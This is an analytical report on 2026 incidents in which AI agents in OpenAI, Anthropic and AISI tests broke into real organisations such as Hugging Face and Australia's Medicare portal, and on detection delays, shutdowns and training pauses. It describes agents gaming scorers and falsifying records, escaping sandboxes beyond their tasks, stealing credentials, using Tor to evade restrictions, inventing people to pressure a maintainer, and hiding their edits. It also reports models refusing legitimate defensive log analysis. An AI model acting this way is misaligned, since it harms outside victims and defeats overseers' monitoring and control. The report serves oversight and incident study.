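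Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the attack either, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs that OpenAI launched from July 7 onwards. Ending the June run would probably have kept its agents from running code on the server and causing the outage, but the research model would still have had the same training, and the next run would still have needed Artifactory. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to keep the evaluation off until it understood why the agents were behaving this way. It could have done so after the outage, but it restarted the evaluation within two days.

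### The agents' pace

At 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again. By then OpenAI was launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, according to Wijk and colleagues. That evening one of these agents started what became the main message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of July 13 about 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined.

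The agents that did join had often received an impossible task, because the specified flaw couldn't be exploited. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. Agents with impossible tasks tried to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the "flag", the piece of data that counts as proof of success. But they believed the scorer would also read their records to see how they got it, and they spent several more days looking for ways around that check. OpenAI doesn't appear to have built one, so the agents could probably have cheated successfully on the first day.

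This search led the agents to Hugging Face. The company concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to its summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, think the agents mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

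On the morning of July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. At 04:38 on July 11, an agent extracted internal data, including more credentials, from one of Hugging Face's machines. After another agent did the same and posted the method, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. By that afternoon, roughly 700 were taking part. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90 percent joined it quickly. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the other agents.

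An agent first ran its own command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 on July 11. OpenAI says the agents went from there to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that work as one system) in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's timeline implies that it took them 6 hours and 36 minutes. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT company, the agents controlled a whole machine by 19:53. At 22:43 a single stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several clusters, because the shared account behind it had far more access than it should have had. OpenAI's longer figure probably runs to the early hours of July 12, when agents first showed that they could change things on those clusters as well as look at them.

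SC World's *Dead drops in public* presents some outside evidence for this, from a threat-intelligence service that happened to record two public repositories where the agents stored material. The service listed 544 items, uploaded between 17:01 on July 11 and 01:38 on July 12. The data cover only a small part of the attack, but the upload times match the hours when both companies say the agents made rapid gains.

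The agents were fast mainly because they made so many attempts. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from July 9 to July 13, most of which failed. A human team could have found the same weaknesses. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the difference was how many paths the agents could test and how quickly they could replace the ones that failed. The agents could also share successes, so a credential that one posted at 05:04 on July 11 was immediately available to every other agent on the board.

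The attack then began to fade before anyone ended it. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. Early on July 12 a large share of the agents' runs stopped, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators don't know why. One possible cause is a built-in limit on the runs. A deliberate shutdown seems unlikely, because OpenAI says it discovered the problem a week later. Hugging Face was probably lucky to face a weaker attack on the day it responded than it had two days before.

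### How Hugging Face detected and contained the attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday, July 16, says that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", after the attackers had moved through its clusters over a weekend. The company therefore most likely detected it on Monday, July 13. The last recorded action was at 14:14 that day, after the security team cut network access. Hugging Face's response time was 57 hours and 36 minutes, measured from the first theft of internal data at 04:38 on Saturday to that last action.

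Detection probably took up most of that time. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through signals from its security tools, and says it found the attack when this system connected several of them. The tools had been producing signals during the attack, but according to noze, the company's systems had not marked the alerts as urgent enough, so nobody understood the full attack in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed it down.

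Stopping the agents may also have taken a while. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. Closing paths one at a time works poorly against an attacker who holds many stolen credentials and can try new paths within seconds. Cutting the network closed all the paths at once, and Hugging Face could do this without access to the machines running the agents.

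Clean-up took longer. Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. To identify which ones the agents had taken, it had to read records that the agents had scrambled. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the records with Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, and ran it on its own machines, which let it do in hours work that would usually take days.

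By then it was too late to protect some of the data. The agents had reached five private datasets related to their tests, and early on July 13 they copied some of the company's source code. Stopping the agents could not undo the copying once it finished, but the owners of the stolen credentials could still make them useless by cancelling them. The agents left customers' public models alone, and a Hugging Face engineer told Forlini that whenever an agent gave the cloud service a destructive command, it requested only a simulation. Hugging Face's logs show no bulk copying from its internal database, but Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such a finding doesn't prove that no data was taken.

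The agents did limited damage mostly because they were looking for something else, and the speed of the response made little difference. They had administrator rights for well over a day, which was enough time to try to destroy the company's data if that had been their goal.

### The shutdown at OpenAI

When Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16, it had already reported the incident to law enforcement but did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and did not know that the attackers were its agents.

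A separate break-in led OpenAI to the answer. On July 13, agents had stolen a key from Artifactory that let them create valid administrator logins. Nobody at OpenAI noticed, so the key was not replaced. On July 19, agents running on a third model found the stolen key where the earlier agents had left it and used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI says the activity against its own systems played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If no agent had attacked OpenAI's systems that weekend, the company might have taken considerably longer to learn about the attack on Hugging Face.

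The alert came at 12:03 on Sunday, July 19, just after five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The monitoring tool had flagged unusual requests from accounts associated with Artifactory, and staff only later connected them to ExploitGym. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

At 14:43 the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets (stored passwords and keys) from one of OpenAI's cloud systems. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which could in principle have helped the agents interfere with detection, though OpenAI does not report that they did. By 15:59 they had full control of the machine that Artifactory ran on. At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account, and by 17:00 an agent had taken over connections that other agents in the test were using. At 17:34, three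 minutes before the shutdown began, one agent solved its assigned task in the intended way.

A stop within two and a half hours of the alert would have protected the 956 secrets. OpenAI doesn't say when the order to stop was given, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay went into waking people, finding the source or deciding what to do. Finding the source probably took much of that time, because the alert identified accounts on a shared server, not a particular run. OpenAI says it is now developing tools to halt evaluations by type across the company, which implies responders had no easy way to do so in July.

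In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. At 00:55 it deleted the account that an agent had created the previous afternoon, more than eight hours earlier. Later that day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face so that the credentials could be canceled, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in on its own systems. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. Each company had evidence that the other needed, and they matched it only because OpenAI reported the stolen credentials. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

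OpenAI stopped the test faster than it stopped the models. On July 20, it blocked all new ExploitGym runs and cut off outside network access for the whole research environment that the agents had used. By July 23, staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down. But OpenAI dates the end of all training and use of the main model to July 25, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy in its report. On July 29, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which staff had overlooked. OpenAI calls this checkpoint "low-traffic", so it had apparently still been in use, and halting the whole family took about ten days. Wider pauses in training came later.

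OpenAI has not reported any harm from the overlooked checkpoint. But the company needed ten days to find every running copy of its models, even though it owned all the machines involved, no longer doubted the danger and had its leadership's full attention on the problem.

The table gives the main intervals. Lengths are calculated from the published times, and are approximate where a source gives only the day.

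| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unexpected file to the first runs stopped in the final shutdown | April 20, 07:59 | July 19, 17:37 | 90 days |
| First forbidden internet access through Artifactory to an internal team noticing such access | May 26, 18:24 | Around the same time | Probably short |
| Alert about network scanning to Artifactory going offline | June 27 | July 5 | 8 days |
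| Security incident opened to rebuilt server online | July 5, 19:50 | July 6, 01:16 | 5 h 26 min |
| Rebuilt server online to renewed internet access | July 6, 01:16 | July 8, 00:06 | 46 h 50 min |
| Renewed internet access to first data taken from Hugging Face | July 8, 00:06 | July 11, 04:38 | 76 h 32 min |
| First command run at Hugging Face to administrator access across clusters | July 11, 16:07 | July 11, 22:43 (Hugging Face); early July 12 (OpenAI) | 6 h 36 min; under 13 h |
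| First data taken to last action at Hugging Face (Hugging Face's response time) | July 11, 04:38 | July 13, 14:14 | 57 h 36 min |
| Renewed internet access to OpenAI's alert (detection) | July 8, 00:06 | July 19, 12:03 | 11 days 12 h |
| Alert to first runs stopped (mostly decision) | July 19, 12:03 | July 19, 17:37 | 5 h 34 min |
| First runs stopped to model family reported shut down | July 19, 17:37 | By July 23 | About 4 days |
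| First runs stopped to end of training and use of the main model | July 19, 17:37 | July 25 | About 6 days |
| First runs stopped to shutdown of the overlooked checkpoint | July 19, 17:37 | July 29 | About 10 days |

OpenAI had about 76 hours after the agents regained internet access to detect them, decide to act and halt them before they took anything from Hugging Face. It began stopping them after about 281 hours, and 98 percent of that time passed before the alert. An instant shutdown on July 19 would still have come eight days too late to prevent the agents from taking anything.

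If OpenAI is right that its new monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, a response as slow as the one on July 19 could still have come in time. That assumes staff would have chosen to stop the runs, which they did not do on June 27. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes of such an alert. This rule addresses the June mistake more directly than better monitoring does.

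### How much rests on OpenAI's word

The independent investigation supports the account of the agents' behaviour much better than it supports the account of OpenAI's response. Wijk and his colleagues focused on July 7 to July 13. They did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the break-in at OpenAI on July 19 or the company's own investigation. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task. Nobody outside the company has therefore publicly confirmed why staff let the run continue on June 27 or what they did in the five and a half hours after the July 19 alert.

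Even within their scope, the investigators depended on OpenAI. They spent six days on its premises, over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and worked from about 1,300 records of agents' runs and a copy of the message board that the company supplied. OpenAI had planned only the first visit but, to its credit, invited them back after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. There was far too much material for them to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7 percent of the records they evaluated also contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation, which had been trying to fool the scorer.

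OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of the arrangement. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The investigators admit that concern for relations with developers affected some of their drafting choices, as METR also admitted in its report on the four companies.

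Hugging Face's timeline is a useful check on OpenAI's account because Hugging Face had its own logs and no reason to flatter OpenAI. It is not fully independent, since OpenAI contributed to it and part of it comes from the agents' own records. The two companies also disagree on some details. Hugging Face's timeline shows agents running commands with full control of an outside server at 04:01 on July 9, while OpenAI's first entry for code running there is at 08:30. The difference of about four and a half hours hardly matters for an attack that lasted days, but it is a reason not to treat the times in these accounts as exact to the minute.

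The biggest unknown is what people at OpenAI knew and said to each other before the attack. The technical report mainly covers the machines, and the company says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signals.

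## Break-ins that developers discovered weeks or months late

After OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic searched the records of earlier agent runs. Each found that its agents had broken into other organisations weeks or months earlier. Those runs had ended before anyone knew about the break-ins, so nobody had stopped the agents.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

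Anthropic began its search on July 23, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That day it found signs that its model Claude might have reached the internet during hacking tests, and it immediately stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified break-ins at three organisations. The review covered 141,006 runs, six of which led to a break-in.

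The tests used environments supplied by Irregular, a firm that builds hacking exercises for AI developers. Claude had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic wrote in its instructions that Claude had no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the machines were connected. The earliest break-ins happened in April. Anthropic gives no exact dates, but the first one went unnoticed for between 12 and 16 weeks.

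One fictional target shared its name with a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason. A chain-of-thought monitor running during the test could have raised an alarm at that point.

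In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One of these belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last of the three break-ins, an unnamed research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the company was real and ended its attack without any prompting.

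PyPI's automatic removal is the only outside intervention that Anthropic describes in any of these attacks. It prevented more downloads, but it could not protect credentials that Claude had already stolen.

Anthropic contacted Irregular and the victims on July 27, three days after finding the break-ins. When it published its account on July 30, it had still not reached one of the three victim organisations. The other two had not noticed the break-ins.

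Anthropic found the first evidence less than a day after it started looking, so almost all of the delay came from nobody looking. Anthropic concedes that checking the internet connections beforehand, or monitoring the logs during the tests, would have helped expose the problem sooner. The problem should have been easy for a monitor to catch, because machines that are supposed to be offline have no reason to contact an outside address.

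METR researcher David Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a badly misaligned model within weeks at most, but he was considering agents that work inside the company. The hacking tests ran on separate infrastructure that the monitors he tested probably didn't cover, so the break-ins don't refute his estimate, but they show that it applied to only part of what Anthropic's agents were doing.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google also had incidents in tests with Irregular. Meta disclosed one on August 5, nine days after Anthropic had alerted Irregular, though the timing may be a coincidence. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies in May. Bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, mentions the Gemini case but doesn't give the dates when Google and the three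 companies learned of it. The delay of at least three months could therefore be due to slow detection, slow disclosure or both.

### OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal

The best-documented delay followed a break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23. Around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia (still June 18 in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to Medicare's statistics portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal files and settings, and created a small test file.

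The government's systems did not detect the break-in. OpenAI found it about 54 days later, while reviewing billions of test and training runs in response to the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the case by August 12, Australian time. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates the discovery to August 11, probably because of the time difference.

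OpenAI waited another 29 days before telling the victim, Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It sent the email at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, to an address meant for security tips from the public. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier. The meeting doesn't show that Altman knew of the break-in at the time.

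The Australian government then added its own delays. Staff at Services Australia first saw the email in a daily check of the inbox, 35 and a half hours after it arrived. They began testing the reported flaw after the weekend, on Monday, September 14, and confirmed it the next day. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email. The email's wording may have contributed to the delay. OpenAI presented it as a report of a "security vulnerability", which a busy reader could easily have taken for a routine tip about a software flaw, when an AI agent had already used the flaw to break in.

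Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in on September 24, 97 days after it happened. He said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The 29 days mattered even though the agent had long since finished, because the flaw was still on a government server and the people who could fix it did not know about it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said in November that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a flaw after its detection and now take about 10 hours. His comparison probably overstates the danger here, since OpenAI had not published the flaw. But another agent or a criminal could have found it independently, as OpenAI's agent had.

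Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6 that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if one uses the internet in an unplanned way. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) adds that the new monitoring lets staff stop training when this happens. Kwon said the alarms had enabled OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours.

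If that is right, it is a great improvement on 83 days. But an alarm can only speed up detection. It cannot shorten a delay like the 29 days when OpenAI already had the facts, so the anger in Canberra probably also contributed to the faster notice.

Companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. On October 12, the parliamentary committee wrote to Albanese proposing that independent experts work inside the leading AI companies and report incidents themselves. This could remove much of the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it, but incidents would be discovered sooner only if the experts also searched the logs.

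On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a separate rapid review by government agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one recommendation that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit, though Infobae describes immediate reporting as a coming obligation. The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Any findings on why Services Australia missed the break-in therefore remain secret.

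### Why nobody had to halt the agents

An agent in a test normally stops when it submits an answer or uses up its allotted time or computing budget. Anthropic's six runs and OpenAI's Medicare run had all ended long before anyone examined them. These cases therefore have a detection time but no decision time or halt time.

The limits on each run did provide a crude automatic shutoff. Developers usually set such limits to control costs, but a limit of a few hours also restricts how much an agent can do unnoticed.

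This protection has gaps. Developers launch thousands of runs, and at Hugging Face agents shared their discoveries through message boards. Stolen credentials and planted files also remain after a run ends. The organisation that Opus 4.7 attacked could not knowingly start cleaning up until Anthropic contacted it, on July 27 at the earliest, so the clean-up time included weeks when the organisation did not know about the attack.

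### A test with an alarm

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident that same summer and caught it within days. From July 25 to July 28, agents in one of its hacking tests attacked real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. It ran the test 122 times on seven models. In ten runs it found 19 forbidden actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

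On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. AISI published its findings ten days after the first forbidden action, on August 4 according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm.

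Detection took about three days, but the agents were still running when the alarm came, so AISI could still stop them. AISI took at most an hour to decide to stop them and do it, compared with more than five and a half hours at OpenAI on July 19. AISI's decision was also easier, because staff quickly traced the alert to a particular run, and stopping a research test had little downside and inconvenienced no customers.

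By the time the alarm came, Mythos 5 had already tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and had invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people. One agent left instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used those instructions.

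These attempts failed because the maintainer refused the code and a member of the public, suspicious of a file, opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI admits that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had accepted the code on the first day, the halt on July 28 would have come too late for anyone who had already installed it.

AISI was also lucky to detect the agent, because it had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. A general security system flagged unusual traffic when Mythos 5 used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The same deception over an ordinary connection might not have triggered any alert, because the agents were allowed online. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block forbidden actions as they happen.

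The table sets out the published dates. A dash means that the accounts above don't give the information.

| Case | Act | Discovery | Halt | Notice to victim | Publication | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | July 23–24 | None; runs already over | July 27; one victim not reached by July 30 | July 30 | Log review |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | — | — | — | — | September | — |
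| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 19 (Australian time) | By August 12 | None; run already over | September 10 | September 24 | Log review |
| Google, three companies | May | — | — | — | September | — |
| Meta | — | — | — | — | August 5 | — |
| AISI | July 25–28 | July 28 | July 28, within an hour | Before August 4; day not given | August 4 | Automatic alarm |

### Whether small harm means small risk

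None of the well-documented break-ins did much damage, but that doesn't show that slow detection is safe. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles called the impact of the Medicare case relatively minor. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records.

Anthropic saw no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and only about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. The most destructive kinds of harm are also hard to miss. A company whose database vanished would investigate that day, so incidents that go unnoticed for months are likely to be milder. However, theft and hidden access can be serious without being visible.

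But as at Hugging Face, the response did little to limit the harm. The harm stayed small because the agents were looking for test answers and health statistics, and because of what happened to be on the machines they entered. An agent trying to gain lasting access to the Medicare server would have had the same 54 days before OpenAI noticed. Albanese made a similar point in November when he said that the direct effects were minor but that an incident elsewhere might be more serious.

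Four break-ins, three by Anthropic's models and one at Medicare, are also too few to establish that such incidents are usually harmless. If one in five did serious damage, and the incidents were independent, there would still be a 41 percent chance that none of the four did (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). And these are only the cases that the companies found. Dave Orr, who leads safeguards at Anthropic, told the October hearing that the company had checked hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar intrusions on Australian sites. That offers some reassurance, although Anthropic ran the search itself.

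Early assessments of harm can also be wrong. In September, Marles said that OpenAI's agents' contact with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal". One of those sites belonged to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Infobae reports that the state's premier, Chris Minns, said an OpenAI agent had accessed a research database there. The two men may have been talking about different visits, but a government that relies on the developer's logs can't easily check.

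The small amount of harm is some evidence about the agents' aims in 2026, but much weaker evidence about how quickly people would catch an agent with worse aims. Anthropic describes no attempt by its models to hide what they were doing. In some runs the models even wrote down that they were attacking a real company, but about three months passed before anyone read it.

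## Pausing training and shelving a model at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026 after learning what their agents had done. Buck Shlegeris had doubted that catching a model misbehaving would persuade its developer to withdraw it, and some catastrophe scenarios depend on his being right. These decisions suggest that he was too pessimistic about whether companies will stop at all. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop soon enough, or stop enough of its work, to prevent serious harm.

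### OpenAI's pauses in the summer

An OpenAI model built for long tasks began working around its controls while employees were using it internally. In one case, according to IT Brief New Zealand, it took steps to get past an automated scanner and wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing so. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, built new tests from its failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. The company disclosed the pause on July 20, several weeks after limited use had resumed.

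OpenAI paused this model before it knew about the attack on Hugging Face, so pressure from that attack can't explain the decision. But its on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue on June 27 despite an alert. OpenAI's readiness to stop seems to have depended on who saw the problem and what they thought it was.

OpenAI stopped much more after learning on July 20 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

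OpenAI doesn't give the dates of those two weeks. If they were over when it announced them on August 18, they began by August 4, at most 15 days after the company learned of the attack and up to ten weeks after a team first noticed forbidden internet access in May.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to examine the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. It restarted the large run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Neither announcement gives a measurable standard that the run had to meet, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

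OpenAI published results from a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests, and a newer model, Astra, never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had been training Astra to respect such limits, and the result may not hold in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic admits that its own pre-release checks did not reveal the severe misbehaviour behind its models' break-ins.

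On August 7 OpenAI had also slowed work on Astra, after concluding that the model might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was responding only to the model's capabilities. This could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after slowing work on it, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

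### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. By September 25 it had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

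The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), connected the pause to incidents during the summer, which would mean OpenAI had waited weeks or months, but the company later named the September escape as the cause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on the day of the escape. The wider pause may have come a few days after OpenAI stopped the first run, but the company still decided far faster than it had in May and June.

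*Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI used the pause to build training environments without internet access and have its strongest models try to break out of them. The models found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and restarted training. It said the tests found no way to get online that agents could "trivially exploit" without the monitors noticing. This does not rule out a route that takes some effort to exploit and that the monitors would miss.

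OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, about three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found during a separate pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

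Outsiders can check one result of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's maintainers then released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. The updates and the record confirm that the tests found a real problem, but they don't show how many others the tests missed.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. If the report is accurate, this is the best single piece of evidence against the premise that developers carry on when their models misbehave. But OpenAI could still use the model internally, and on October 1 it resumed internal use of its most advanced models, possibly including this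 one.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found the first signs of the break-ins. It also paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk RL environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks, for several weeks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists Anthropic's conditions for resuming. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier, an automated detector that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers had to commit to checking that each test environment was sealed, that its tasks could be solved and that a monitor could end a run.

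By August 31 the hacking tests and most RL had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review, and others for a newer version of the classifier. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* considers the RL pause Anthropic's most important measure, but notes that the company says little about it and suspects the pause was smaller than OpenAI's.

Anthropic had interrupted training twice earlier in the year, before anyone knew of harm to outsiders. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to please a grader. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. In April Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments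 in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

Anthropic's staff also sometimes continued despite a warning. Human reviewers dismissed some automated flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In the spring effort, Anthropic also focused on training and internal agents and paid little attention to outside tests, where Claude's first break-ins happened that April.

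In November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, although no incident had prompted it to. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic will extend it if security has not improved enough by then, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects, which will recover some of the lost time.

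The table lists the main stops. A dash means that the accounts above don't give the information.

| Stop | Trigger | Delay once the company knew | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-task model | Model worked around its controls | — | Internal use of one model | Limited use resumed weeks before July 20 | New tests; monitoring of whole sessions |
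| OpenAI, RL | Attack on Hugging Face | At most about 15 days | RL on latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation; wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest RL run | Attack on Hugging Face | — | One planned run | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, September | Research model reached the internet | Up to five days | Training, evaluation and tool use of most capable models | 11 days | Break-out tests; fixes; better monitoring and shutdown |
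| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeded its scope in tests | — | Planned October release | — | — |
| Anthropic, hacking tests | Signs of break-ins | Same day | Hacking tests | Resumed by August 31 | Classifier; rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic, RL | Break-ins | — | Higher-risk environments | Several weeks; some still paused on August 31 | Classifier; manual review for some |
| Anthropic, pretraining | No incident | Not applicable | Next main model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security |

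### What the companies kept running

The stops before July were narrow and became public only later. The broad stops came after agents had harmed outsiders, and they lasted days or weeks. The September pause followed a minor escape, but OpenAI was by then under close public scrutiny, so it is hard to say whether the company would have paused as much over the same escape a year earlier.

Both companies also kept offering models that had misbehaved. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, published in August, says the company's pause was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, was one of OpenAI's commercial models, and the announcement doesn't mention withdrawing it. Mythos 5 had carried out one of Anthropic's three break-ins, and at the end of August the company was still giving selected partners access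 to it without the usual safeguards against hacking.

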